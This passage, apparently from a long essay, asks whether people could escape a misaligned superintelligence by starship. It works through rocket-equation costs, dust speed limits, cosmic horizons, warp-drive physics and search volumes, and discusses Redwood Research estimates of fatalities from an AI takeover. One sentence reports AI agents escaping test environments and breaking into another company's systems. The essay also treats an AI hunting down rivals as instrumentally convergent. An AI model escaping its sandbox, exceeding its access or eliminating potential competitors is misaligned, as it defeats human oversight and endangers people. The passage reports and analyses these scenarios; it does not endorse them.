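A warning of a few months would not allow a second escape. By the time the colonists saw the launch, the pursuer, travelling at 0.9c, would be only 0.42 light-years away. If they left at once at 0.1c, directly away from it, it would reach them after 6.3 months instead of 5.6. They could use the time to scatter or prepare a defence. The warning grows in proportion to the distance from Earth, so colonists 100 light-years away would have 11 years. These figures assume that the colonists are watching Earth, that the launch is bright enough to see, and that it happens at Earth rather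 than closer to them.

### The cost of a passenger ship

At 0.1c, every kilogram of ship has a kinetic energy of

½ × (3 × 10^7)² = 4.5 × 10^14 joules.

A ship of 1,000 tonnes, which is small for a permanent home, would need 4.5 × 10^20 joules. The world now uses about 6 × 10^20 joules a year, so the launch would take about nine months of the world's energy use, or a year and a half if half the energy is wasted.

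The ship also has to slow down. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out what this would cost for uncrewed probes that could settle other galaxies. They assumed that a fixed launcher, such as a long electromagnetic gun or a laser, would accelerate each probe from home, so that the probe carried fuel only for braking. The mass it must carry follows from the relativistic rocket equation:

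launch mass ÷ arrival mass = e^[(c/u) × artanh(v/c)]

Here u is the engine's effective exhaust speed, or its specific impulse expressed as a speed. Armstrong and Sandberg put it at 0.567c for matter-antimatter annihilation, 0.0843c for nuclear fusion and 0.0397c for nuclear fission. Because of the exponential, the fuel needed for braking rises very steeply with cruising speed. The table shows how many kilograms have to leave for each kilogram that arrives. The figures for a slower ship, at 0.1c, use the same exhaust speeds.

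| Cruising speed | Antimatter | Fusion | Fission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 1.2 | 3.3 | 12.5 |
| 0.5c | 2.6 | 670 | 1 million |
| 0.8c | 6.9 | 450,000 | 1 trillion |
| 0.99c | 107 | 4 × 10^13 | 10^29 |

With fusion engines, the 1,000-tonne ship would weigh 3,300 tonnes at launch. Accelerating it to 0.1c with a launcher that wastes half its energy would take about five years of the world's present energy supply. A group with self-copying factories could plausibly collect that much energy from sunlight in space, given some years to build.

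At 0.5c the same ship would weigh 670,000 tonnes at launch and need about 9 × 10^24 joules, or 15,000 years of present world energy use. To collect that much energy near the Earth in one year, at one-third efficiency, the group would need solar collectors with a larger area than the planet's surface. Self-copying machines might eventually build them, but the group would have to finish before someone else finished an AI.

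These estimates depend heavily on the assumed engines. *Specific Impulse and the Fuel Component of the Probe's Mass* credits Oliver Habryka with noticing that the 2013 exhaust speeds may be unreasonably high, and concludes that the true values may decide whether there are enough resources to colonise space at all. Halving the exhaust speed squares the mass ratio, which raises it from a million to a trillion for fission at 0.5c, but only from 3.3 to 11 for fusion at 0.1c. Armstrong and Sandberg admitted that fission braking was probably their least conservative assumption, but they also left out magnetic sails, which would slow a probe by pushing against the magnetic field of the galaxy it was entering. If sails work well, fast ships would need much less fuel than the table implies.

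### Why a pursuer can be lighter and faster

Unlike a pursuing superintelligence, people need air, food, room and shielding. Armstrong and Sandberg estimated that a ship carrying human couples, life support and a factory would weigh thousands of tonnes, accelerate poorly and have social problems. For their own probes, they assumed a self-copying payload of 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. A 1,000-tonne ship would weigh about 33 million times as much as that payload.

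Nobody knows how to build the 30-gram payload. Armstrong and Sandberg reasoned partly from acorns, which weigh as little as a gram and grow into large trees that make more acorns. They took Freitas's 1980 design for a 500-tonne self-copying factory as a cautious upper limit. If a pursuer needed a 500-tonne payload, it would have only a small advantage in mass over a 1,000-tonne passenger ship.

A pursuer that only had to destroy the ship could be much simpler than either design, because it would not have to copy itself or brake. If a one-kilogram object at 0.5c hit a ship travelling away from it at 0.1c, their relative speed would be 0.42c and the collision would release about 9 × 10^15 joules, the energy of a 2.2-megaton bomb. Launching the object would take 1.4 × 10^16 joules. The energy needed to launch 1,000 tonnes at 0.1c, even without any braking fuel, could launch more than 30,000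 of these objects at 0.5c. They would need some means of steering and would have to know where the ship was. Even so, braking would greatly increase the energy needed by people who want to settle somewhere, and would hardly affect an attacker who only wants to kill them.

Passengers also limit how hard a ship can accelerate. At one g (the acceleration of gravity on Earth), a ship takes 35 days to reach 0.1c, a delay that matters little. But it travels 4.6 × 10^13 metres in that time, so a gun that launched it would have to be ten times as long as the distance from the Sun to Neptune. A probe that could withstand 100,000 g would need a gun slightly longer than the distance from Earth to the Moon. A laser needs no long barrel, but it has to stay on target over the same distance.

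A ship accelerating at one g takes 6.8 years, as measured from Earth, to reach 0.99c. In the race at 0.99c against a pursuer at 0.999c, this slow start would shorten the 1,100 years to about 1,000 if the pursuer reached full speed almost immediately.

Uploading would remove most of these disadvantages. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that 100 terabytes would record the connections in a human brain. At the density of DNA, roughly a million such records fit into a gram. Centauri Dreams' *Dreaming of von Neumann* (2008) discusses self-copying probes that would carry uploaded minds, build a colony from local material and give the settlers robot bodies. In the comments, the site's administrator describes Freitas's idea for a starship the size of a sewing needle, which could carry thousands of uploaded people. In *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022),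 Olson also expects an intergalactic civilisation to spread without human bodies, because sending them would take enormous resources.

People who left as uploads might be as light and fast as anything that chased them, but uploading would have to work before superintelligence arrived. Den Otter had hoped it would, and Yudkowsky's timetable left barely enough time for it. Some would also deny that uploading lets anyone escape. The administrator of Centauri Dreams argued that an upload is a copy, and that the original person's consciousness still ends when that person dies. On this view, only copies would travel on the needle, and the original people would remain on Earth with the AI.

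### Dust and the highest practical speed

The travellers would do best if the practical speed limit were well below the speed of light, because they too could then reach that limit. Sandberg points out that once both sides are travelling at the limit, neither is faster, so whichever left first stays ahead.

Space contains enough dust to make such a limit plausible. At 0.1c, a grain of 2.5 millionths of a gram hits with about 1.1 million joules, more than the grenade blast that Armstrong and Sandberg expected their probes to survive. Sandberg gives a simple upper bound, which is that the impact must not carry enough energy to break every chemical bond in the craft. For a diamond craft of mass m and a grain of mass g, the bound is

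γ = 1 + km / (gc²)

where k is 66 million joules per kilogram. The Lorentz factor, γ, equals 1 for an object at rest and grows without limit as its speed approaches that of light. For the same grain of dust, the formula gives about 0.13c for a craft of 30 grams, 0.63c for one kilogram and 0.91c for five kilograms. For 1,000 tonnes it gives no limit that matters.

Heavy ships therefore have one advantage over light pursuers, but it's smaller than the formula suggests, because a pursuer can use a shield or bring spares. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that for a journey between galaxies, launching 40 probes at 0.99c would be enough for one to arrive, and two would be enough at 0.8c or 0.5c. But the space between the stars of our own galaxy is much dustier. They thought launching probes at these speeds directly from the Sun might be unfeasible, and suggested staging points a few thousand parsecs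 outside the galaxy (a parsec is about 3.3 light-years). If that's right, neither side could run the 1,100-year race in the table, since most of it would take place inside the Milky Way.

Interstellar gas also limits a craft's speed. At 0.86c, the thin hydrogen strikes the front of the craft with 46,000 watts per square metre, over 30 times the strength of full sunlight at Earth. Sandberg expects the heat and radiation to become a problem for anything made of ordinary molecules at a Lorentz factor of a few. Living passengers would have trouble sooner than a machine would, so a practical speed limit would help uploaded travellers the most. A ship carrying people would still be slower than its pursuer unless its owners could pay for the energy and shielding.

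### A pursuer that can afford to wait

A superintelligence could build up its energy supply before launching anything. Armstrong and Sandberg describe how self-copying machines could take Mercury apart and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. They start with one square kilometre of solar panels and assume that each batch of material takes five years to process and put in orbit. The work speeds up as new collectors power more mining, and Mercury is used up in a little over 31 years. The Sun puts out 3.8 × 10^26 joules every second, more than the world would use in 600,000 years at the present rate.

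Suppose the travellers leave at 0.1c with a ten-year head start, and the AI then spends 31 years building its swarm before launching any probes. By then the travellers are 4.1 light-years away, and they reach the nearest star less than a year later. A probe travelling at 0.99c arrives about three and a half years after them, so they have had little time to settle.

In a similar example from Sandberg, one group starts with 80% of a solar system's resources and sends a probe to a star 200 light-years away at 0.83c, which takes 240 years. Its rival can reach only 0.55c, so a direct flight would take 361 years. But if the rival first settles nearby systems and uses their resources to launch a faster probe, it can arrive first, after 214 years. This works only if it spends between 7 and 40 years collecting resources. People fleeing a superintelligence could do this too, but each stop would give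 it a chance to catch them. Sandberg concludes that among mature groups starting at the same place and time, the one with the most resources wins unless the other surprises it. A surprise would mean leaving early and in secret, which raises the separate question of whether they could hide.

Sending many ships in different directions would protect people from accidents, but it would not exhaust a pursuing AI's resources. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a complete swarm of solar collectors around the Sun could launch 1.5 billion 15-tonne fusion probes at 80% of the speed of light with six hours of its energy output. An AI that knew where a million refugee ships were could send a thousand probes after each of them.

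A slow pursuer could also eventually catch people who left if it copied itself and spread in every direction. At a tenth of the speed of light, the machines would cross the Milky Way in about a million years, plus the time spent at each stop. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) models self-copying machines spreading through the expanding universe at this speed from 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. In the model, they would have overrun half the universe by today if such an outbreak started more than about once per million galaxies. If the machines spread at close to the speed of light, once per billion galaxies would be enough.

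As far as anyone knows, no self-copying machines have reached Earth, and Kipping treats this as a sharp limit on how common aggressive self-copying technology can be. This is mildly encouraging for people who leave, because superintelligences that expand without end may be rare. But the evidence is weak, because people could only have evolved somewhere the machines hadn't yet reached.

### Beyond the cosmic horizon

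The expansion of the universe might help a ship that left the galaxy to escape. A LessWrong commenter, discussing disasters that spread at the speed of light, wanted to put a copy of themselves on a ship fast enough for that expansion to carry it out of reach.

Distant galaxies are moving away from ours at an accelerating rate. Light that leaves Earth today will never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance, because the space in between grows faster than the light can cross it. Sandberg puts this limit, the reachability horizon, at 4.71 billion parsecs (about 15.4 billion light-years) in today's distances. If travellers settled beyond the horizon of a pursuing superintelligence, nothing it launched could reach them.

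The expansion also slows the travellers. A ship that coasts away from Earth keeps passing galaxies that are themselves receding from Earth, in the same direction as the ship. The farther it goes, the faster the local galaxies recede, and the smaller its speed is relative to them. No force acts on the ship. At speeds well below that of light, its speed relative to its surroundings is

v = v₀ / a

where v₀ is the launch speed and a is the factor by which distances in the universe have grown since launch. When they have doubled, the ship passes its neighbours at half its original speed. A coasting ship therefore has a maximum range, however long it travels. Stopping to refuel and speed up again extends the range, as Sandberg shows with calculations by Stuart Armstrong.

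| Launch speed | Maximum range, coasting | Maximum range with constant refuelling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 4.0 billion light-years | 7.7 billion light-years |
| 0.8c | 7.6 billion light-years | 12 billion light-years |
| c (light itself) | 15.4 billion light-years | 15.4 billion light-years |

Stopping every billion years achieves nearly all of the gain, but each stop gives a pursuer time to get closer to the travellers.

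To get away for good, they have to reach a place that is inside their own range but outside the pursuer's. In today's distances, the horizon shrinks by about one light-year per year, so a pursuer that leaves ten years late loses about ten light-years of range out of 15.4 billion. If both sides refuel often enough to hold their speed, each one's range is proportional to its speed, and the travellers have somewhere safe to go only if

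v/w > 1 − t/D

where t is the head start in years and D is 15.4 billion. With ten years, they have to match the pursuer's speed to within about 0.65 parts per billion. Against a pursuer at practically the speed of light, that means a Lorentz factor of roughly 28,000, thousands of times higher than the level at which Sandberg expects radiation to become a problem.

If a practical speed limit held both sides to exactly the same speed, the condition would be true, but the safe region would be a shell less than ten light-years thick at the edge of the travellers' range. Galaxies are typically millions of light-years apart, so the shell would be almost empty. Getting there would also take more than 300 billion years, because a ship covers less and less of the remaining distance as space expands. The travellers might do better never to settle, and let the expansion widen the gap between them and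 the pursuer.

The horizon would not protect travellers within our own galaxy, because gravity holds galaxies and clusters together against the expansion of the universe. Two places in the same cluster remain within reach of each other, so the travellers would have to leave the cluster before the expansion began to separate them from anyone who stayed.

Sandberg notes that even a slower group can escape permanently if its head start is long enough. For travellers at 0.99c and a pursuer at 0.999c, both refuelling as they go, the same formula gives a required head start of about 140 million years.

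## What faster-than-light travel would change

All these head starts depend on nothing being able to travel faster than light. If a superintelligence found a way to do so, even a head start of 140 million years might not be enough.

### Why physicists doubt it

Passengers can cross enormous distances in a lifetime without travelling faster than light. Barzegar, Buchert and Vigneron (2026), in *General formalism, classification, and demystification of the current warp-drive spacetimes*, recall a 1957 calculation by the physicist Edwin McMillan, in which a steadily accelerating ship covers 1.2 billion light-years in 21 years of ship time. More than 1.2 billion years pass on Earth during the trip. The ship is still slower than light, because a flash of light that left with it would arrive first.

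A ship that could do that could also travel into the past, because observers in relative motion disagree about the order of events that are too far apart for light to link them. Shoshany and Snodgrass (2023), in *Warp Drives and Closed Timelike Curves*, work through a round trip. The ship flies out from Earth at speed v₁, lands on a space station that is moving away from Earth at an ordinary speed u, and flies home at speed v₂ as the station's crew would measure it. With all speeds in multiples of c, and both flights faster than light, the ship gets home before it left if

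u > (v₁ + v₂) / (1 + v₁v₂)

If a ship travels at 10c each way, the station it visits has to be moving away from Earth at only about 0.2c for the ship to get home before it left. If the station moves at 0.5c and the outward flight takes a year, special relativity implies that the ship returns 3.2 years before its departure. An AI with such a ship could reach Earth before the travellers had left, so their head start would give them no advantage. Many physicists suspect that some law prevents time travel, an idea called the chronology protection conjecture. Such a law might well prevent faster-than-light travel too.

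The best-known proposal for getting round the limit is the warp drive, which the physicist Miguel Alcubierre described in 1994. A bubble of curved space surrounds a flat region that holds the ship. With c set to 1, the geometry is

ds² = −dt² + dx² + dy² + (dz − f v dt)²

where v is the bubble's speed and f is a function that equals 1 at the centre and falls to zero far away. Where f is zero, the formula describes ordinary flat spacetime. At the centre it describes flat spacetime that moves along at v, and the equations put no limit on v. The passengers feel no acceleration, and the ship never overtakes a light ray beside it inside the bubble. In Alcubierre's version, space contracts ahead of the ship and expands behind it, but *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) notes that José Natário found a bubble in 2002 that does neither.

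Einstein's equations determine what matter a given spacetime geometry would need. Alcubierre's bubble needs negative energy, typically in vast amounts. Physicists test for negative energy with "energy conditions". A geometry satisfies the weak energy condition if every observer moving slower than light would measure an energy density of zero or more. The null energy condition is a similar requirement for light rays, and any geometry that breaks it also breaks the weak one.

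Quantum theory permits small amounts of negative energy. But Barzegar and colleagues cite a 1997 calculation by Michael Pfenning and Larry Ford that a faster-than-light bubble would need an absurdly large amount, packed into walls about as thin as the smallest length that physics can describe. Later designs need less. Other physicists found that a crew could not create or control such a bubble on demand, and that radiation building up at its edge would probably destroy it.

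### Claims of warp drives without negative energy

In 2021 the physicist Erik Lentz claimed that a faster-than-light bubble could run on ordinary plasma with only positive energy. In *Introducing Physical Warp Drives*, Bobrick and Martire (2021) also claimed that positive-energy drives were possible, but only below the speed of light. They argued that faster-than-light drives may always need negative energy, and said their conclusions did not support Lentz's.

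Jessica Santiago, Sebastian Schuster and Matt Visser replied in 2022 that supporters of these drives had calculated the energy density for only one convenient family of observers, whereas the weak energy condition covers all observers. Lentz's drive seems to violate the condition even for that family. *Violations of the Weak Energy Condition for Lentz Warp Drives* (2025) reports a numerical calculation in which those observers find regions of negative energy. Barzegar and colleagues add that his construction does not solve Einstein's equations.

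The general proofs against faster-than-light drives have limits. *Observer-robust energy condition verification for warp drive spacetimes* (2026) explains that the null-energy result of Santiago and her colleagues needs extra conditions, and that an earlier proof by Ken Olum depends on how he defined faster-than-light travel. Huey's toy model in *Membrane Models as a Means of Propulsion in General Relativity* (2023) falls outside the assumptions of the Santiago proof. It joins different regions of spacetime along thin membranes, goes faster than light and satisfies the weak energy condition everywhere. But it is a long way from a design for a ship. The membranes do not close up into a finite bubble, and Huey did not examine whether the model is stable or how quantum effects would change it.

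The most detailed claim for a slower-than-light warp drive comes from Fuchs, Helmerich and colleagues (2024), in *Constant Velocity Physical Warp Drive Solution*. They model a shell with 2.365 times the mass of Jupiter, an inner radius of 10 metres and an outer radius of 20 metres, and report that it satisfies all the energy conditions while moving at a constant speed. Barzegar and colleagues object that the method fails at its first step, because it assumes positive pressure, while Einstein's equations require negative pressure at the inner surface. That step also assumes equal pressure in every direction, which Fuchs and colleagues had already said does not hold at the inner surface. They calculate unequal pressures for the final shell, so the objection may not settle whether that shell works.

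It would be little use to refugees even if it did. Fuchs and colleagues don't know how to accelerate the shell, and say that throwing mass out behind it, as a rocket does, would quickly become impractical. At 0.1c, its kinetic energy would be

½ × (4.49 × 10^27) × (3 × 10^7)² = 2 × 10^42 joules,

which is everything the Sun puts out in about 170 million years.

Faster-than-light travel might also use a route prepared in advance. Lobo (2026), in *Intrinsic spatial-strain shortcuts in general relativity*, analyses a corridor that shortens distances along its length and stretches them sideways. In one of his examples, light gets through in about half the usual time. He proves that every such corridor of finite length violates the null energy condition somewhere, even when the total energy inside it is positive. He assumes the corridor already exists and leaves open how anyone could make one.

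### Who would gain from it

A head start can protect people who leave at close to their pursuer's speed if faster-than-light travel is impossible, but almost nothing protects them if it is possible and the AI develops it first. Suppose travellers have fled at 0.5c for 1,000 years when the AI builds a ship that does 100c. They are 500 light-years away, and the AI catches them in about five years. Light from the launch would take 1,000 years to reach them because they are still moving away at 0.5c, so they would get no warning. The cosmic horizon would not protect them either, because it marks how far light can get. A pursuer that sustained 10c could reach ten times as far in every direction, and slower travellers could never get beyond its range.

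If the travellers master faster-than-light travel first, they can go much farther before the AI starts. But once the AI has the same technology, they must keep moving at least as fast as it does, or hide. They may also help the AI develop it. The AI would learn that faster-than-light travel was possible if it saw them leave, and any notes, prototypes or colleagues left on Earth could show it how.

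The remaining case is that faster-than-light travel is possible but nobody has discovered it when the AI appears. The hedge then depends on whether the AI would discover it, and the AI would probably do so before the travellers, because a superintelligence is by definition the better researcher. It could also use a whole solar system's resources for experiments, while the travellers would have only what was on their ship. Even if both made the discovery, the AI could probably build a faster drive from it.

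The travellers have to discover faster-than-light travel before anything catches them, but the AI could discover it 10,000 years after they left and still overtake them. At 0.5c they would be 5,000 light-years away by then, which a ship at 100c would cover in about 50 years. However, the failures of the published designs make it seem likely that the laws of physics forbid such travel, in which case the AI's intelligence would not help.

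A rough calculation shows when the possibility would help the travellers. Let e be their chance of escape if nothing can beat light, h their chance of getting faster-than-light travel first if it is possible, and r their chance of surviving if they do. Assume that they always die if the AI gets it first. The possibility then improves their chances only if

h × r > e

If e is 25% and r is 80%, they would need a 31% chance of making the discovery first, which seems far too optimistic for a few people on a ship. But if e is only 1%, a chance just above 1.25% would be enough. People with almost no hope of an ordinary escape might therefore want faster-than-light travel to be possible, even though the AI would probably get it first.

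The kind of faster-than-light travel matters as well. If it worked only through prepared corridors, somebody would have to lay each new corridor at or below the speed of light. The AI could travel faster than light only through space that its machines had already reached. Travellers beyond the end of its network would keep their head start unless they laid a corridor behind them, which the AI could follow.

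### How much space the AI would have to search

The best argument that faster travel could help the travellers concerns the size of the search. If they could be anywhere within a distance R of Earth, the volume to be searched is

V = (4/3)πR³

so doubling the distance makes the volume eight times as large. With a drive that does 100c and a ten-year lead, they could be anywhere within 1,000 light-years, among something like ten million stars. A single searcher that spent one day at each star would need about 27,000 years, without counting travel. The travellers might also stay in the dark between stars, where a searcher could miss them unless it came close.

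This protection is weak against searchers that copy themselves. The table assumes that each searcher can stay at one star or, if the travellers are in open space, detect a ship within one light-day.

| Greatest distance from Earth | Stars to check | Doublings for one searcher per star | Light-day regions to check | Doublings for one searcher per region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 light-years | About 10 | 4 | 5 × 10^10 | 36 |
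| 100 light-years | About 10,000 | 14 | 5 × 10^13 | 46 |
| 1,000 light-years | About 10 million | 24 | 5 × 10^16 | 56 |

Searching ten times as far means searching a thousand times as much space, but the AI needs to double the number of searchers only ten more times. If each doubling took five years, 56 doublings would take 280 years. The searchers would need enough energy and material, and a faster-than-light drive might be too large or take too many resources to make in such numbers. Beyond about 1,000 light-years, the number of stars also grows more slowly than the cube of the distance, because the Milky Way is a fairly thin disc.

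The searchers also have to reach the places they search. If both sides have the same top speed and the AI starts τ years late, then t years after the travellers left, it can have reached at most this fraction of the volume where they might be:

(1 − τ/t)³

If travellers leave ten years before the AI and both expand at the same speed, the AI could reach less than 0.1% of the volume open to the travellers 11 years after they leave, 73% after 100 years and 97% after 1,000. The rest is a shell at the outer edge. Travellers who keep moving outwards at full speed stay in that shell, but the AI could eventually reach any who settle.

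A detectable trail would help the AI even more than extra searchers, because the AI could search along a line instead of throughout a volume. Over 1,000 light-years, it would have to check a few hundred thousand light-day steps instead of 5 × 10^16 regions. *The Search for Technosignatures* mentions a hypothetical effect, which some physicists dispute, in which a warp bubble sweeps up particles in its path and accelerates them. Katy Clough and colleagues have suggested that future detectors might pick up gravitational waves from a collapsing bubble. Barzegar and colleagues reply that anyone advanced enough to build a warp bubble would foresee the collapse and avoid it, but refugees using the first drive ever built might not be able to.

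Faster-than-light travel would also let the AI look into the past. Light from the travellers' departure would still be spreading through space, so the AI could fly ahead of it and watch them leave. It could do the same with light from any later stop, if its instruments were good enough.

### What the empty sky suggests

The Fermi paradox is the puzzle that people see no sign of other civilisations, although the universe seems to have room for many. A misaligned AI does not obviously explain this, because an AI that destroyed its makers could spread through space, where people might expect to see it. In a LessWrong discussion, *ai as a resolution to the fermi paradox*, the commenter turchin pointed out that even an AI that later broke down might first have launched self-copying probes. If many AIs had done so, their probes should be here. Another commenter replied that most goals would not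 require such probes.

*AI X-risk is a possible solution to the Fermi Paradox*, a LessWrong post that its author calls very speculative, argues that faster-than-light travel would change this. The post responds to a remark by Yudkowsky, who doubted, partly because of the Fermi paradox, that a superintelligence could travel faster than light.

The author argues that a misaligned AI able to expand faster than light might take over the whole universe fairly quickly, leaving nobody alive to observe anything and preventing new civilisations from arising. Every observer would therefore live before the first such AI and see no sign of one. Humans see no sign of one, so the author infers that they may be the first civilisation, or nearly the first, and may be about to build that AI. An AI limited to the speed of light would not have this effect, because other civilisations would have time to develop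 far away.

The author admits that faster-than-light travel may be impossible, or may work only through something like wormholes that somebody first has to tow into place. The universe might also be too large for even exponential growth to fill. If AI is not going to destroy humanity, the author thinks the argument reverses, and human existence suggests that faster-than-light travel is impossible or that AI disasters are very unusual. One commenter preferred the simpler explanation that life is rare and nobody else is out there. A reply objected that life appeared early on Earth, which may mean that it starts easily. Others suggested that advanced civilisations stay hidden or destroy themselves with physics experiments.

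Yudkowsky and the post draw opposite conclusions from the empty sky because they treat human survival differently. Suppose someone gives faster-than-light travel a 10% chance of being possible and thinks that, if it is, about five such AIs should already have appeared. The chance that none has is then e^−5, or 0.7%. If survival counts as ordinary evidence, the 10% falls to less than 0.1%. The post's reply would be that some civilisation has to come first, and that in such a universe only the first one ever gets to look. Its members should therefore expect an empty sky, which is not evidence against faster-than-light travel. Philosophers have not settled which way of reasoning is right.

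The argument has little bearing on plans for the ships. If the post is right, the ships are useless because the AI would overtake them. If survival is evidence against faster-than-light travel, the travellers still have to outrun an AI limited to the speed of light. If life is rare, the empty sky does not show how fast an AI could travel. The travellers should plan for a pursuer that cannot travel faster than light, because they could do little about one that can.

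## Whether a superintelligence would pursue those who leave, and whether they could hide

All these races assume that the superintelligence wants to catch the people who left. In 2005 the Lifeboat Foundation was promoting a "space ark" as insurance in case runaway nanorobots destroyed life on Earth, and it invited the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to join its scientific advisory board. Aaronson (2005) declined in *Missing the boat*, because he thought the danger was small and doubted that anyone could tell whether an ark would raise or lower the overall risk. A commenter added that hoping to escape intelligent robots by ship was silly, because if they wanted to, they could easily chase it down or talk the passengers out of leaving. The best-known version of the escape plan mostly skipped the question of whether the robots would want to do either.

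### Mars as a refuge from AI

That version comes from a 2012 conversation between Elon Musk, the founder of SpaceX, and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. Maureen Dowd reported it in Vanity Fair in 2017. According to Newser's summary of her article, *Elon Musk Is Quite Frightened of the Robots Taking Over* (2017), Musk wanted a settlement beyond Earth partly as a "bolt-hole" in case AI turned on humanity. In Dowd's account, Hassabis answered that the AI would follow people there.

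Musk's biographer, Isaacson (2023), tells the story differently in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*. He writes that Musk wanted to go to Mars in case of world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation, and that Hassabis told him to add AI to the list. Musk said nothing for almost a minute, and soon afterwards invested $5 million in DeepMind to keep an eye on it. In the New York Times version, which Gizmodo quotes, Hassabis said the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow and destroy humanity on Mars too.

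Hassabis's recollection is closer to Isaacson's account. In a 2025 Guardian interview, which Fanatical Futurist's *Hassabis thinks the AI revolution will be 10x bigger and faster* (2025) reprints, he remembered Musk describing Mars as a backup planet and doubted that Musk had thought much about AI by then. If he is right, Musk probably began to see Mars as a refuge from AI only after Hassabis had raised the problem with that idea.

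Isaacson describes Elon Musk in the spring of 2023 wondering how much time was left to build a self-sustaining Mars colony before an AI apocalypse. Musk concluded that getting to Mars had become "far more pressing", and that he should also start an AI company. According to UnHerd (2025), the investor Peter Thiel claimed in June 2025 that Musk had changed his mind the year before, because he had come to believe that both the US government and "woke AI" would follow him to Mars. Thiel's account is second-hand, and he was talking about politics at least as much as survival.

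Since then, neither Hassabis nor Musk has said much about fleeing. *Top Google exec says AI will rival humans in just 5 years* (Burleigh, 2025) reports Hassabis's prediction that people will "colonize the galaxy" in 2030, in an era of human flourishing. In that forecast, people leave Earth because AI has gone well. In August 2026, Musk answered a warning that nobody can keep a god on a leash with "I hope AI is nice to us" (*Elon Musk says he 'hopes AI is nice to us'*, Teslarati, 2026). In a podcast interview, he again gave a rogue superintelligence as one reason to prepare for catastrophe, but this time he proposed storing a copy of Earth's knowledge on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space (*Elon Musk fears global catastrophe and wants to preserve humanity's knowledge*, Entrevue).

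An AI might not need to follow people to Mars to harm them. Becker, in *Tech oligarchs are gambling our future on a fantasy*, points out that the residents of Musk's colony would depend on SpaceX for everything, including air. An AI that controlled SpaceX's computers could send a faulty update to the life-support system by radio, which takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, or stop the supply ships and wait for supplies to run out. AI agents have already carried out attacks over a network. In July 2026, as Teslarati describes, agents escaped from OpenAI's test environments and broke into systems at the company Hugging Face.

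A colony is out of reach in this sense only when it can make its own air, spare parts and computer chips, and can check its own software. A nanofactory would make the air, parts and chips, but if its control software came from Earth, the colonists would have to trust that software too.

### Reasons to give chase

People who leave with nanofactories can build powerful computers and might eventually build a superintelligence of their own. *But why would the AI kill us?*, a LessWrong essay, argues that an AI would find it easier to take people apart for materials than to monitor them well enough to stop every attempt at building a competitor. The argument is about people on Earth, but it is stronger for people several light-years away, who would be much harder to monitor.

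A rival could also take a surprisingly large share of the universe. Suppose that both AIs send out settling probes at the same speed w, that neither attacks the other, and that each keeps whatever it reaches first. If the rival starts at a distance d from the first AI, and a time t later, its share of the distant universe is

share = ½ × (1 − wt/d)

provided that wt is less than d, which means the first AI's probes haven't yet reached it. The share is large because the rival is closer to everything on its own side of the sky. Travellers 4.2 light-years from Earth whose AI started 2.1 years after the first one, with both sets of probes moving at nearly the speed of light, would end up with about a quarter of everything. Preventing that might cost the first AI one small projectile.

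A superintelligence would have a reason to pursue those who leave if they could become competitors. A competitor could interfere with any large-scale goal, so AIs with very different aims would share an interest in removing competitors and collecting resources. Writers on AI call this instrumental convergence.

The travellers' own use of resources is a weaker motive for pursuit. A habitat that runs on one megawatt uses about 3 × 10^-21 of the Sun's output, which seems too little to justify a war. But if its descendants' energy use grew by 1% a year, it would match the Sun's entire output in about 4,800 years. An AI that planned that far ahead might prefer to act against the habitat while it was small.

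If an AI wanted every star for its own purposes, its machines would eventually reach the travellers' star, even if the AI wasn't pursuing them and had never heard of them.

### Reasons to leave them alone

An AI's goals might also be confined to Earth, for example if it cared only about one company's profits or the readings on one machine. It would then have little use for other stars, although it might still worry that the travellers would come back and interfere. An impatient AI might ignore even that danger if it were centuries away. No general argument shows that an AI would have either trait, since both depend on what its training happened to produce.

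The same is true of any concern for humans. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* guesses that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, there would be a 25% chance of human extinction within 300 years, and that on average about half of the people now alive would die.

The estimate is this low mainly because keeping people alive would probably delay the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Keeping people only as uploads might take a trillionth. The author thinks an AI would probably be willing to give up that much, either because its training left it with a little concern for humans or because other powerful beings, such as aliens it met later, would reward it for doing so. He puts the chance of at least a slight motive to spare people at about 85%, and the chance that a slight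 motive would not be enough at about 20%. It might not be enough if, for example, several AIs were racing each other and none could risk the delay.

A commenter who accepted much of this reasoning put the chance of an AI having even slight concern for humans at no more than 10–15%. He argued that making an AI care about them for their own sake would take very successful alignment work, and that an AI aligned that well would probably not have seized power. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* collects an earlier argument on this question between the researchers Paul Christiano and Nate Soares. The person who posted it considered the question unresolved.

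An AI would give up even fewer resources by sparing a distant ship than by sparing the Earth. But the ship makes a lasting difference only if the AI kills the people near it and leaves distant ones alone. Nobody needed to leave if it spares people on Earth, and leaving only gives people more time if it wants every star.

Redwood's figures suggest that leaving by ship would prevent perhaps a fifth of the extinction risk. Of the 25 percentage points of risk, about 15 come from industrial expansion, which would also reach the travellers unless they stayed ahead of it. Another 4 come from AIs that want to kill people or alter them beyond recognition. Only about 5 come from the takeover itself, when an AI might kill people because they could resist, and a ship that had left years earlier might escape that. Leaving would do more for the individual passengers, because the author expects about 35%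 of people to die even when humanity survives, and some of those deaths would be avoidable from a distance.

Musk hopes that an AI trained to be curious would find humans worth keeping. 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026) presents in Chinese an interview, broadcast on 20 October 2026, in which he told Isaacson that a superintelligence would treat people like chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching them from a distance without ruling them. Such curiosity might protect people on Earth, but the AI could also want to study those who had left. It would still have the usual reason to stop them from building a rival.

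### How visible a ship would be

If an AI did look for the travellers, they would have to keep it from noticing their heat. Nearly all the power a habitat uses ends up as heat, and in empty space a closed habitat can lose heat only by radiating it. At room temperature, about 300 degrees above absolute zero (300 K), an ideal radiator gives off

5.67 × 10^-8 × 300^4 = 459 watts per square metre.

A habitat that uses one megawatt therefore needs about 2,200 square metres of radiator. It glows in the infrared, at wavelengths around a hundredth of a millimetre, and from far away it looks like a warm asteroid 26 metres across.

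The radiation spreads out over a sphere, so the power reaching each square metre of a telescope at distance d is

F = P / (4πd²)

where P is the habitat's power. At twice the distance, the signal is a quarter as strong.

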